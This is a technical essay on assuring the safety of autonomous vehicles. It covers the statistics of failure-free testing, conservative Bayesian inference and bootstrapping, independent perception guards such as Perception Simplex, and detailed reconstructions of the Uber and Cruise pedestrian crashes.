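e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = 3.0 / *n*

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003 failures per hour. A uniform prior gives the same value.

Under these formulas, testing cannot show that a system meets the airliner limit. A system would need a billion hours of testing to have a 50 percent chance of surviving a billion hours. That is 114,155 years, which Bloomfield and Rushby round to 115,000. Showing a 95 percent upper bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take three times as long. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce the billion-hour test to 114 years.

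Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA and considered whether faster testing could help. Faster testing could help for a system that receives one input a day. If a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing the system to a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission would take about 1.3 years. But a flight control system handles ten or more inputs every second, so its tests run little faster than real operation.

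Computers have since become much faster and cheaper, which makes very long simulated tests feasible. Looking back on their work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this but point out that doubt remains about whether the simulator reproduces real conditions and whether the program marking each test as a success or failure is right. They also reject the idea, which others have attributed to them, that one numerical limit applies to all software. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it.

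### What 271 million miles show

The same formulas work with miles in place of hours. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's record contains about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. For three events, the 95 percent upper bound is about 7.75/*n* instead of 3/*n*, because if 7.75 events were expected, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be 5 percent. This gives an upper bound of about 29 such crashes per billion miles, which is still 87 percent below the human benchmark of about 214.

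Deaths are much rarer. Waymo includes fatal crashes in its serious injury category, so there can be at most about three. The table shows the bound that each possible count would support:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound, per billion miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 |
| 1 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 23.2 |
| 3 | 28.6 |

Even with no fatal crashes, Waymo's record could only just support the claim that its cars are no more deadly than average human drivers, whose rate is a little over 10 deaths per billion miles. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways and rural roads. This limit agrees with an often-cited calculation that 275 million miles without a fatality would give 95 percent confidence in matching the American average.

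Supporting a claim of one death per billion miles would require three billion miles without a death, or about 15 years of driving at Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026. A fleet whose true rate was one per billion would have only a 5 percent chance of driving that far without a death, so the cars would have to be considerably safer than the target to be likely to pass.

A fleet like Waymo's, with 95 percent fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers, plausibly kills fewer people too, but this assumes that a similar share of serious crashes are fatal for both. A car that usually brakes early but occasionally fails to recognise a person at all could have few serious crashes but an unusually high proportion of fatal ones.

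### Conservative Bayesian Inference

The uniform prior suits people who know nothing about a system. Engineers who have analysed its design would like to use what they have learned. Ordinary Bayesian methods require them to state a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail.

Conservative Bayesian Inference (CBI) requires the assessor to state only part of a prior belief, such as "I am 80 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand". The assessor then uses the most pessimistic result given by any prior that fits this statement (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*).

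Strigini and Povyakalo, in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, developed a version that starts with confidence that a system has no faults. Suppose assessors are 95 percent confident that a system is fault-free, and so will never fail, but have no idea how often it would fail if they are wrong. The system then runs for *n* hours without a failure. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would have survived those *n* hours. Its chance of surviving 11*n* hours is *x*¹¹. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of surviving the next 10*n* hours is:

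(0.95 + 0.05*x*¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05*x*)

The assessors do not know *x*, so they choose the value that makes the result as small as possible. If *x* is near 0, the test would almost certainly have revealed the fault. If *x* is near 1, the fault is so rare that it will probably stay hidden for the next 10*n* hours as well. The worst case is *x* ≈ 0.78, for which the formula gives 0.964. A system with this *x* would pass the test 78 percent of the time but have only a 9 percent chance of surviving the next 10*n* hours.

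This type of calculation is behind Bloomfield and Rushby's claim that, with 95 percent confidence in the assurance, *n* failure-free hours make another 10*n* likely. With the uniform prior, the chance would be 1/11, or 9 percent. Most of the difference comes from what the assessors believed before the test:

| Prior confidence that the system is fault-free | Guaranteed chance of surviving 10*n* hours, before the test | After *n* failure-free hours |
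|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 15.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 59.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 92.7% |
| 95% | 95% | 96.4% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.3% |

With 95 percent prior confidence, the test adds only 1.4 percentage points. It adds more when the claim covers a shorter period. According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), assessors who want 95 percent confidence in another 5*n* hours need 92 percent prior confidence. They need 82 percent for another *n* hours and 50 percent for another *n*/5 hours.

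### What could justify the prior

For conventional software, the prior comes from understanding the design and from aviation's record of successfully verifying code. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of excellent development and independent checks that include statistical testing.

Even for conventional systems, such confidence can be badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues mention that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples.

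A small doubt about the safety argument can account for nearly all the risk. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an analysis that puts the probability of an accident at 10⁻⁷ per mission. If there is a 10 percent chance that the analysis is wrong and the true probability is 10⁻², the overall probability is:

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

That is ten thousand times the stated figure, and improving the analysis from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ would make almost no difference to it.

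Nobody can seriously claim that a learned component has a high probability of being fault-free. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rejects this assumption for self-driving software because it relies on imperfect machine learning. Testers of SMIRK, the experimental emergency brake, had already seen its network miss pedestrians. Once a component has failed, the probability that it is fault-free is zero, however well its developers followed their process.

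Assessors could instead start with confidence that the failure rate is very low. Bishop and colleagues consider this more realistic for cars, but the resulting argument is weaker. If assessors claim only that the rate is probably below one failure in 1,000 trips, the worst case is always a rate of exactly one in 1,000. A billion trips without a failure would not improve the prediction beyond that, so they would need new evidence to support a tighter bound.

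A strong enough belief of this kind reduces the driving required. The 275 million fatality-free miles fall to 69 million if assessors are already 90 percent confident that the cars are 100 times safer than the target. But this means being 90 percent confident of less than one death per 10 billion miles, a much bolder claim than the one they want to prove.

A developer's earlier successes are another possible source of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that, if a method has produced an ultra-reliable system in each of *k* projects, someone with no other information should put the chance of success in the next one at (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2), which reaches 95 percent after 18 successes. Developers of self-driving systems have no such record, and to use one they would first have to establish that all 18 earlier systems were ultra-reliable, which is the same problem they face with the new system.

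The prior is easier to justify for a simple conventional guard. Bishop and colleagues think the prior is plausible for vehicles that do limited tasks in protected places, such as a self-moving crane in a factory, because the guard can be simple and thoroughly verified. They do not extend this to cars on public roads, where dangerous situations may be too complex for a simple guard to detect or resolve. From the dependability perspective, CBI therefore makes modest amounts of testing useful, but only where engineers can build a guard they understand.

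### Bootstrapping

Operators can deploy a new system before they have shown that it meets its lifetime reliability requirement. In bootstrapping, they start with a small fleet, use its safe operation to justify a larger one, and repeat. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which the lifetime requirement is a billion hours, but a small first fleet will run for only 100,000 hours in its first year. With a strong prior and conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), 10,000 hours of testing can support a claim about that year. Safe operation during that year then supports a claim about the next.

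The rate of growth matters because a larger fleet uses up the hours covered by a safety claim more quickly. Suppose the prior allows a claim about five times the operation so far. If the fleet stays the same size, one safe year supports a claim, at the chosen confidence, that the next five years will also be safe. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time. The fleet then reaches six times its present total √6 ≈ 2.45 years after it started, so one safe year supports a claim about only the next 1.45 years.

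Bishop and colleagues simulate five vehicles that run for 24 months before a factory starts adding ten a month. With the same multiplier of five, the original fleet could have continued for ten years. Once production starts, that period drops to about ten months. If the factory adds only three vehicles a month for the first year, the period never falls below about 15 months. Operators can use the calculation to see when their evidence is running short and slow production.

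Bishop and colleagues also work out an early test programme for cars on public roads. The assessors are 80 percent confident that the accident rate is no more than 10⁻⁸ per kilometre and want a 90 percent chance of no accidents, which gives a multiplier of three. One car runs for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. If there are no accidents, those 13 vehicle-months support another 39, enough to run the nine cars for 4.3 months. Bishop and colleagues consider the approximation acceptable for the first 100 vehicle-months, which is a million kilometres if each car drives 10,000 km a month, and less than 1/400 of the distance Waymo has driven.

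Philip Koopman rejects bootstrapping as a substitute for other evidence of safety. In *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), a talk on autonomous vehicles, he groups it with phased deployment and arguments that software is "probably perfect", and concludes that these schemes "won't work the way you hope they will". He considers it unsafe to remove the safety driver in order to gather evidence of safety, because the public bears the risk before the evidence exists. He also objects that the first users face more danger than later ones.

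Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Koopman criticizes only bootstrapping from tests and experience alone, and that he accepts bootstrapping that starts from justified prior confidence. They agree that early users face a higher estimated risk, but consider this ethical if the risk is tolerable at every stage.

The reply works for an aircraft or a machine with simple safeguards, but Koopman's criticism still applies to a car that depends on learned perception, because the necessary prior is missing. Developers can expose fewer people to risk by expanding the fleet slowly, but a safe month with a few cars does not show that the next month with more cars will be safe enough.

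Bootstrapping also helps little once accidents begin. A single failure disproves the claim that a system is fault-free, but even a car that meets its safety target will eventually have one. If the target is one accident in 100 million kilometres, a car that exactly meets it has about a 10 percent chance of an accident in the first 10 million. Someone who sees that accident cannot tell whether the car meets the target and was unlucky or is ten times too dangerous. Bishop and colleagues say their method cannot yet handle this stage. After many more kilometres, developers can use ordinary statistics to measure the accident rate directly, as Waymo now does for injury crashes.

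### When the past stops being a guide

All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same, but a software update changes the system. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman warns that one bad update could erase a car's statistically proven advantage over human drivers. Waymo's fleet drove about 18 million miles from the wide release of its August 2025 software until the fix for school buses was complete. Taken alone, 18 million miles without a death would give an upper bound of 167 deaths per billion miles, about 16 times the human rate.

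Developers could count miles driven before an update as evidence for the updated system if they could show that the update made it no worse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes recent extensions of CBI that do this under stated assumptions about improvement. Those assumptions are hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do, and that the only apparent way to gain high confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards. Retraining makes the assumptions even harder to justify because it can change a network's response to scenes unrelated to the original fault.

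Changes in the surroundings have a similar effect. Driving in summer provides little evidence about performance in winter, and one test car cannot sample all the regions where a future fleet will operate. Traffic will also change as more of it becomes driverless. Bishop and colleagues suggest that this could make roads safer, in which case older evidence would tend to underestimate safety.

Tests mislead if they do not reflect real use. Testers have to choose situations at random according to the operational profile, which driving around without a plan does not do. They also have to judge every outcome correctly. If a guard brakes and no crash follows, nobody can observe whether there would have been one without the braking. Salako and Muhammad explain that analysts must reconstruct what would have happened from recorded data, and that the result depends on the model they use.

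Missing detail can also create false confidence. Salako and Muhammad describe a hypothetical safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A less detailed log might record four errors but not their types. Salako and Muhammad find that even pessimistic assumptions about the missing information can lead assessors to make dangerously optimistic claims.

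### Rare situations that do not thin out

Developers hope that a system will become safer as they find and fix its faults. How quickly this happens depends on how the remaining risk is spread across different kinds of situation. Suppose a car fails in certain kinds of situation, kind *i* occurs *rᵢ* times per mile, and the developers permanently fix each kind after seeing it once. After *M* miles, the expected failure rate is the sum of *rᵢ*e^(−*rᵢM*) over all the kinds.

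These invented examples begin with the same failure rate:

| | A few common kinds | Many rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 10 | 10,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | once in 10 million miles | once in 10 billion miles |
| Failures per million miles at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Kinds still unseen after 100 million miles | 0.005% | 99% |
| Failures per million miles afterwards | 0.00005 | 0.99 |

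In both cases, the developers have fixed nearly every failure they have seen. This almost solves the problem when there are a few common kinds of failure, but when there are many rare kinds, about 100 fixes have reduced the failure rate by 1 percent. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare cases like these together make up a large share of the total.

The best evidence for such a pattern comes from conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. In their analysis of the testing of a command and control system, total testing time increased almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time between failures increased less than fourfold.

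Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six experimental programs to estimate how long this process would take to reach the airliner limit. For one program, developers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Across all six, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the early trend continues and that every repair works.

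An open world keeps producing new combinations of people, vehicles and objects, so there is good reason to expect many rare kinds of dangerous road situations, although nobody can infer their distribution from old software faults. If so, a long record can still measure a fleet's overall failure rate on the roads where it drives, because that rate reflects how often rare situations occur there. The record offers less assurance about a new city, where the fleet will meet different rare situations.

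## Can a conventional guard protect a system that must perceive?

A guard needs a model of the road to check a planned manoeuvre. Several proposed guards use the local model that the car's own learned perception builds. For example, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the AI Safety Force Field check that an action will not create an unsafe situation, and REDriver checks planned trajectories against Chinese traffic laws. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that such guards inherit any error in that model.

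The alternative is to give the guard its own simple sensors, which engineers can assure by conventional means. These sensors may show that something solid is 30 metres ahead, but not what it is or what it is about to do, so the guard can do little except brake, sometimes needlessly.

### The Uber crash second by second

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was more than 100 metres away. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, the federal agency that investigated the crash, reconstructed what the software did next:

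| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
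| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its previous positions. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the previous positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no known movement. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It treated objects labelled "other" as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It therefore predicted several paths for her, but none led fully into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

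Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed a one-second delay during which the software rechecked the hazard and the human operator could take over. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and begin to slow gently. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked up about a second before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

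A guard that detected only whether objects were present would not have needed to classify the woman. It would have needed to record her position, however she was labelled, and compare that position with the path the car was about to take. Checking her position against the main software's list of detected objects would not have been enough, because she was already on that list.

The guard would also have had to act quickly. When the pedestrian was first partly in the car's path, the car was about 28 metres away. Braking at 7 m/s², the most Uber's software allowed, would have stopped it in about 27 metres. Braking at 9 m/s², which the police judged possible on that road, would have taken about 21 metres. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was 22 metres away, and braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. These estimates leave out the time needed for the guard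 to react and for the brakes to reach full force.

To act earlier, the guard would have had to allow for where she might go. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needed 2.8 seconds to stop. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 4.2 metres in that time, about the width of a lane on that road. A guard that allowed for this much movement would brake for anyone within a lane's width of the car's path, including people waiting at the kerb.

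The car, a Volvo, already had a separate emergency braking system, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her in 17 of them, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it reduced impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was designed to respond to pedestrians. The system also had to classify her as a pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby note that some such systems use learned perception themselves, so the result supports an independent guard more clearly than a conventional one.

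Uber and Volvo had practical reasons for not running both systems at once. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber moved its radars to another frequency after the crash, agreed with Volvo on priorities for the brakes, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also removed the one-second delay and made the software keep an object's previous positions when its label changed. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at its new maximum test speed of 25 mph.

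Uber then ran its revised software on the sensor data from the crash. The software recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact, far sooner than Volvo's system. Good learned perception can therefore give a vehicle more time to brake than a last-second guard can. But Uber tested the revised software on a crash it had already studied, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

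### Perception Simplex

A short survey in *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) identifies missed objects as a recurring problem in fatal crashes of cars under automated control. The paper's design, of the same name, applies the Simplex principle to this problem by having a simple, verifiable obstacle detector check a neural network.

The first step is to reduce the guard's task. To avoid a collision, a car has to detect which parts of the road are occupied, but it doesn't have to identify what occupies them. It also doesn't need to detect anything completely hidden behind another obstacle, because it will avoid the one in front. If the guard underestimates the distance to an obstacle, the car only brakes too early, but overestimating the distance may cause a collision, so engineers need a strict limit on overestimates.

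The guard finds obstacles with Depth Clustering, a conventional lidar algorithm. A spinning lidar has a vertical stack of laser beams. In any direction, the lowest beam hits the road near the car, and each higher beam hits it further away until one strikes an object. The algorithm takes each pair of neighbouring points and calculates the slope of the line between them:

slope = arctan(difference in height / horizontal distance)

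The slope is close to 0° on a flat road and 90° on an upright surface. If it changes by more than 10° from one pair of points to the next, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

This rule is simple enough to analyse mathematically. Suppose two beams hit an upright obstacle on flat ground. Let *α* be the slope from the last point on the road to the first point on the obstacle. The slope between the two points on the obstacle is 90°, so the slope changes by *α* and then by 90° − *α*. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, well above the threshold. The algorithm therefore cannot miss such an obstacle if it is tall enough for two beams to hit.

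Bansal and colleagues extend the analysis to obstacles that only one beam hits, sloping surfaces, hills, gaps beneath vehicles and measurement noise. They derive how tall an obstacle must be at each distance for the algorithm to always detect it. For the main lidar in a data set recorded by Waymo's cars, this height was less than half a metre throughout the sensor's 75-metre range. Nobody can derive a comparable limit for the neural networks that detect objects in self-driving cars.

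While the car is driving, the guard compares its obstacles with the objects that the network has found. If the network has missed an obstacle that the car could hit before it can stop, the guard applies the brakes. The car must also stay slow enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. If *D* is that distance minus a safety margin, *a* the braking rate and *L* the longest computing delay, the maximum speed is:

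*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

In their simulation, which used a 32-beam lidar and obstacles at least 0.75 metres high, this speed was 17.71 m/s, or about 40 mph. This implies that detection was certain only within about 21 metres, although the lidar's range was 100 metres. The next table applies the formula to other conditions. The braking rate for a wet road is an assumption, and the range in haze and fog follows the researchers' rule of thumb.

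| Conditions | Certain detection within | Braking rate | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, dry road | 21 m | 7.5 m/s² | 40 mph |
| Clear air, wet road | 21 m | 4 m/s² | 29 mph |
| Haze, dry road | 10 m | 7.5 m/s² | 27 mph |
| Dense fog | 1 m | any | no guarantee |
| Clear air, dry road, Waymo's 64-beam lidar | 75 m | 7.5 m/s² | 75 mph |

There is no guarantee in dense fog because the algorithm needs at least one point on the road in front of the obstacle, and the nearest such point was 3.9 metres away. A better lidar could raise the limit to motorway speeds (last row).

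The formula also needs an accurate computing delay. The researchers assumed 10 milliseconds, but the longest delays they measured in the guard's two stages add up to 48 milliseconds. Using that figure lowers the limit only slightly, from 17.7 to 17.4 m/s.

### How well the guard performed

Bansal and colleagues tested the obstacle detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's data. The scenes contained 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision, and an automatic check counted 7,402 of them as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by eye and concluded that the detector had found all of them. In 153 cases, the human-made label was too large or in the wrong place, and in ten the detector had split one vehicle into two objects.

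If the 7,565 cases were independent, finding no misses among them would support a 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate of about one in 2,500. The evidence is weaker than that because many of the cases show the same object in successive frames. Confidence in the detector therefore has to come mainly from the mathematical analysis, as it does for other conventional guards.

That analysis covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. Depth Clustering also groups points into objects and filters out noise, and the guard depends on those steps too. An error in either one could remove an obstacle that the verified step had correctly marked.

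The team then tested the complete guard in simulation, with a car approaching a stationary vehicle at speeds from 5 to 40 m/s. They deleted the vehicle from the network's output, so that only the guard could prevent a collision. Below 17.71 m/s, the guarded car had the same results as a car that braked as hard as possible from the start. Above that speed, the guarded car had more collisions.

The guarantee applies only to stationary obstacles and those moving away from the car. It does not cover a person who steps into the road or a vehicle approaching from the side. Bansal and colleagues also limit the guard to objects that the network has missed. If a deer jumps in front of the car and the network fails to detect it, the guard brakes. Once the network detects the deer, the guard stops intervening, even if the car then hits it, because hitting the deer may be safer than the alternatives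 and the guard cannot compare the options.

The Uber crash would have fallen outside this guarantee because the pedestrian was moving across the road and the car was travelling faster than the limit in the simulation. Uber's software had also detected her but predicted the wrong path. Bansal and colleagues include the crash in their survey because, they say, the changing labels led the software to ignore her existence. Whether their guard would have braked depends on whether engineers count an object as detected when it appears in the software's list or only when the planner takes it into account.

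### Letting the guard use learned information

Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it can stop the car for an object that is safely to one side. Its successor, Synergistic Simplex, lets the guard use the neural network's lane detection. Designers normally avoid this because an error in the network could then mislead the guard.

To determine when a guard may use a learned function, Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a diagram whose arrows show how a fault in one function can spread to others. The guard on the obstacle detector may use a learned function only if no chain of arrows connects that function to the detector in either direction. For example, the guard may not use the output of an earlier processing step that also feeds the detector, because one fault in that step could both make the detector miss an obstacle and mislead the guard.

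If lane detection meets this condition, the original guarantee still holds when obstacle detection is the only thing that fails. Neither design offers a guarantee when lane detection fails, but Synergistic Simplex is then somewhat riskier. Let *f₁* be the probability that a lane fault leads to a system failure, *f₂* the probability that a missed obstacle does so without a guard, and *f₃* the probability that the lane fault misleads the guard. If lane detection and obstacle detection are both faulty, the probabilities of a system failure are:

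| Design | Formula | With *f₁* = 0.5, *f₂* = 0.8, *f₃* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | *f₁* | 50% |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f₁* + *f₂f₃* − *f₁f₂f₃* | 70% |
| No guard | *f₁* + *f₂* − *f₁f₂* | 90% |

The numbers in the last column are invented. Bansal and colleagues defend the extra risk by comparing lane detection to the brakes. A car that cannot find its lane is already dangerous, as is one with failed brakes, so the guard can reasonably rely on both.

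Lane information lets the guard respond in proportion to the danger. It brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away. The team tested this in a driving simulator with stationary obstacles, clear daylight and no other traffic, running each design ten times in each situation:

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time for completed routes |
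|---|---|---|---|
| Network without a guard | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Using lane information therefore prevented most of the unnecessary stops without causing a collision. Ten runs is a small sample, but a difference of one against seven would be unlikely by chance.

The design can also send information in the other direction. Before braking, the guard gives the planner the missed obstacle's location so that the planner can choose a safe route. The driving network in the main experiment could not accept this input, so the researchers tested the idea with a different planner in another simulator. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane, in cases where the planner changed lanes early enough. In the main experiment, every guarded car had stopped in front of the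 obstacle. The researchers have not yet tested both directions in one system.

The main weakness is the claim of independence. A single neural network produced both the lane and obstacle outputs from the same camera and lidar inputs. Bansal and colleagues state that neither output depends on the other, but they did not measure how often both are wrong at once. Low sun could hide both a lane marking and a stopped car. The guard might then detect the car but place it in the next lane, and release the accelerator when it should brake. Developers would need to measure how errors in the two outputs coincide before relying on this design.

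### Diversity and shared failures

The same question arises whenever designers rely on diversity, using differently designed channels in the hope that they will not fail together. Suppose a car has two perception systems, and each misses a dangerous object once in 10,000 encounters. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object once in 100 million encounters (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸).

Now suppose that some of the misses happen in situations that defeat both systems. If *p* is each system's probability of a miss and *β* is the share of misses that are common to both, the probability that both miss is:

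*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

| Share of misses in common | Both systems miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | once in 100 million encounters |
| 0.01% | once in 50 million |
| 1% | about once in a million |
| 10% | about once in 100,000 |
| 100% | once in 10,000 |

With only 1 percent of misses in common, the pair fails 100 times as often as it would if the two systems were independent. A third system would not help if it failed in the same situations.

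Developers can test how often two perception systems miss the same object, but only to a limited precision. To show with 95 percent confidence that the second system shares fewer than 1 percent of the first system's misses, they would have to observe about 300 misses by the first and find that the second detected the object every time. If the first system misses one object in 10,000 encounters, that takes about three million encounters. Showing that fewer than 0.01 percent are shared would take about 300 million, as many as demonstrating a combined failure rate of 10⁻⁸ directly. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that several perception systems together are generally more reliable than one, and that developers can establish modest confidence in their independence. But they see no feasible way to establish the strong independence needed to simply multiply the systems' failure rates.

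They expect shared failures because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. They give the example of a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, in which a person was thrown into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. Developers of different perception systems might all have failed to include such an event in their training and test data.

### The Cruise crash

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the event from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. A woman crossed the road against the signal as the Cruise car and a Nissan beside it moved off from a traffic light. She passed in front of the Cruise car, which kept accelerating because its learned software predicted that she would be out of its way in time. Oncoming traffic then blocked her, and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph.

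The Cruise car had tracked her for more than half a minute, and one of its cameras recorded the impact. Its software stopped tracking her about a second after the Nissan hit her and recognised her only intermittently after that. She entered the Cruise car's lane about 6.5 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it struck her. According to the investigation, braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her. The car sent its first braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

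The car ran over her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, and one-twentieth of a second later the car started moving again to pull over, dragging her about six metres at up to 7.7 mph. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent, the engineering firm that analysed the crash, traced the decision to keep moving to errors about where she was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. The woman survived with severe injuries.

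The crash shows how one unusual event can disrupt several functions at once. The software no longer reliably recognised a pedestrian, but a simpler check still detected that something occupied the space ahead and triggered the late braking. This supports using a guard that does not depend on classification. At 18.4 mph, the car needed about 4.5 metres to stop when braking at 7.5 m/s². A guard that reacted as soon as the pedestrian entered the lane would have had about a quarter of a second to detect her and apply the brakes.

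Another simple measurement, wheel slip, ended the dragging. Her body resisted the car's movement and made a front wheel spin. The software detected the slip and stopped the car without recognising that anyone was underneath. Without this check, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. The measurement was useful because it did not depend on the sensors that no longer detected her. Designers may gain more from measuring different physical quantities than from training a second network on similar images.

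A forward obstacle detector would have helped little after the impact, because the car's body hid much of the area around the woman from its lidar. Perception Simplex's guarantee also excludes anything closer than the nearest point where a lidar beam reaches the road, although Bansal and colleagues suggest adding lower sensors to cover that area.

After a problem, a car tries to reach a stopped state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. Pulling over to the roadside is often sensible, but in this case it caused further injury, and staying still would have been much safer. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because their collision detection software could make them pull over when they should remain still, according to NHTSA. A fallback that involves moving needs perception too, so designers cannot assume that it is safe merely because it is simple.

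Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a different way of combining perception systems, which might help when people or vehicles suddenly disappear from view. Most systems turn the latest sensor data into a list of objects. In their proposal, the car uses its local model to predict what the sensors should detect next, and a large error triggers a second process that looks for an explanation. For example, if a vehicle that has been visible for some time vanishes, the second process might infer that an undetected white lorry is hiding it and make the car drive more cautiously. In the Cruise crash, the sudden loss of a pedestrian beside the car could have triggered similar caution. Bloomfield and Rushby claim only modest confidence in this design and would still back it up with a conventional guard.

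### What emergency braking leaves out

Even a perfect emergency brake would address only some of the ways cars cause harm. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories. In Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are more than twice as common as front-to-rear ones. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that existing emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. As of mid-2025, American regulators planned to require emergency braking on new cars and light trucks by September 2029, and to hold it to a higher standard than the voluntary one the tested systems met.

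A guard for intersections would have to predict how crossing traffic will move, which the proofs for Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex do not cover. Bansal and colleagues argue that their guarantee is still useful on motorways, where barriers separate oncoming traffic and most vehicles ahead are moving away. But the guarantee would not cover a vehicle that cuts in and then brakes.

Reducing false alarms also has drawbacks. Uber's one-second delay used up most of the time left for braking, and the lane information in Synergistic Simplex makes the guard depend on a learned component.

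Some harms involve no collision. San Francisco reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis interfered with emergency services. A taxi that stops in front of a fire engine may have detected every obstacle correctly and still delay the crew. Emergency braking cannot resolve this, because the taxi has to recognise the fire engine, work out where the engine needs to go and move out of its way.

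## Can a system tell when it is outside its limits?

An emergency brake reacts to an obstacle, but a car can be in difficulty well before there is an obstacle to detect. Supporters of all three views therefore want a vehicle to slow down, stop or hand over control when it leaves the conditions it was built for. To do so, it has to detect that it has left them. This involves three different tasks:

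- Detecting departure from the operational design domain (ODD): a car meant for clear weather drives into fog.
- Detecting novelty inside the ODD: in clear weather, the car meets a kind of vehicle that did not exist when its training ended.
- Recognising uncertainty about something familiar: a shape 100 metres ahead could be a pedestrian or a post.

A system can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a network that reads traffic signs in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data may cover it poorly. The network may also fail to learn another sign because of how its developers trained it, and will then make mistakes on images that look normal.

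### Monitoring the ODD

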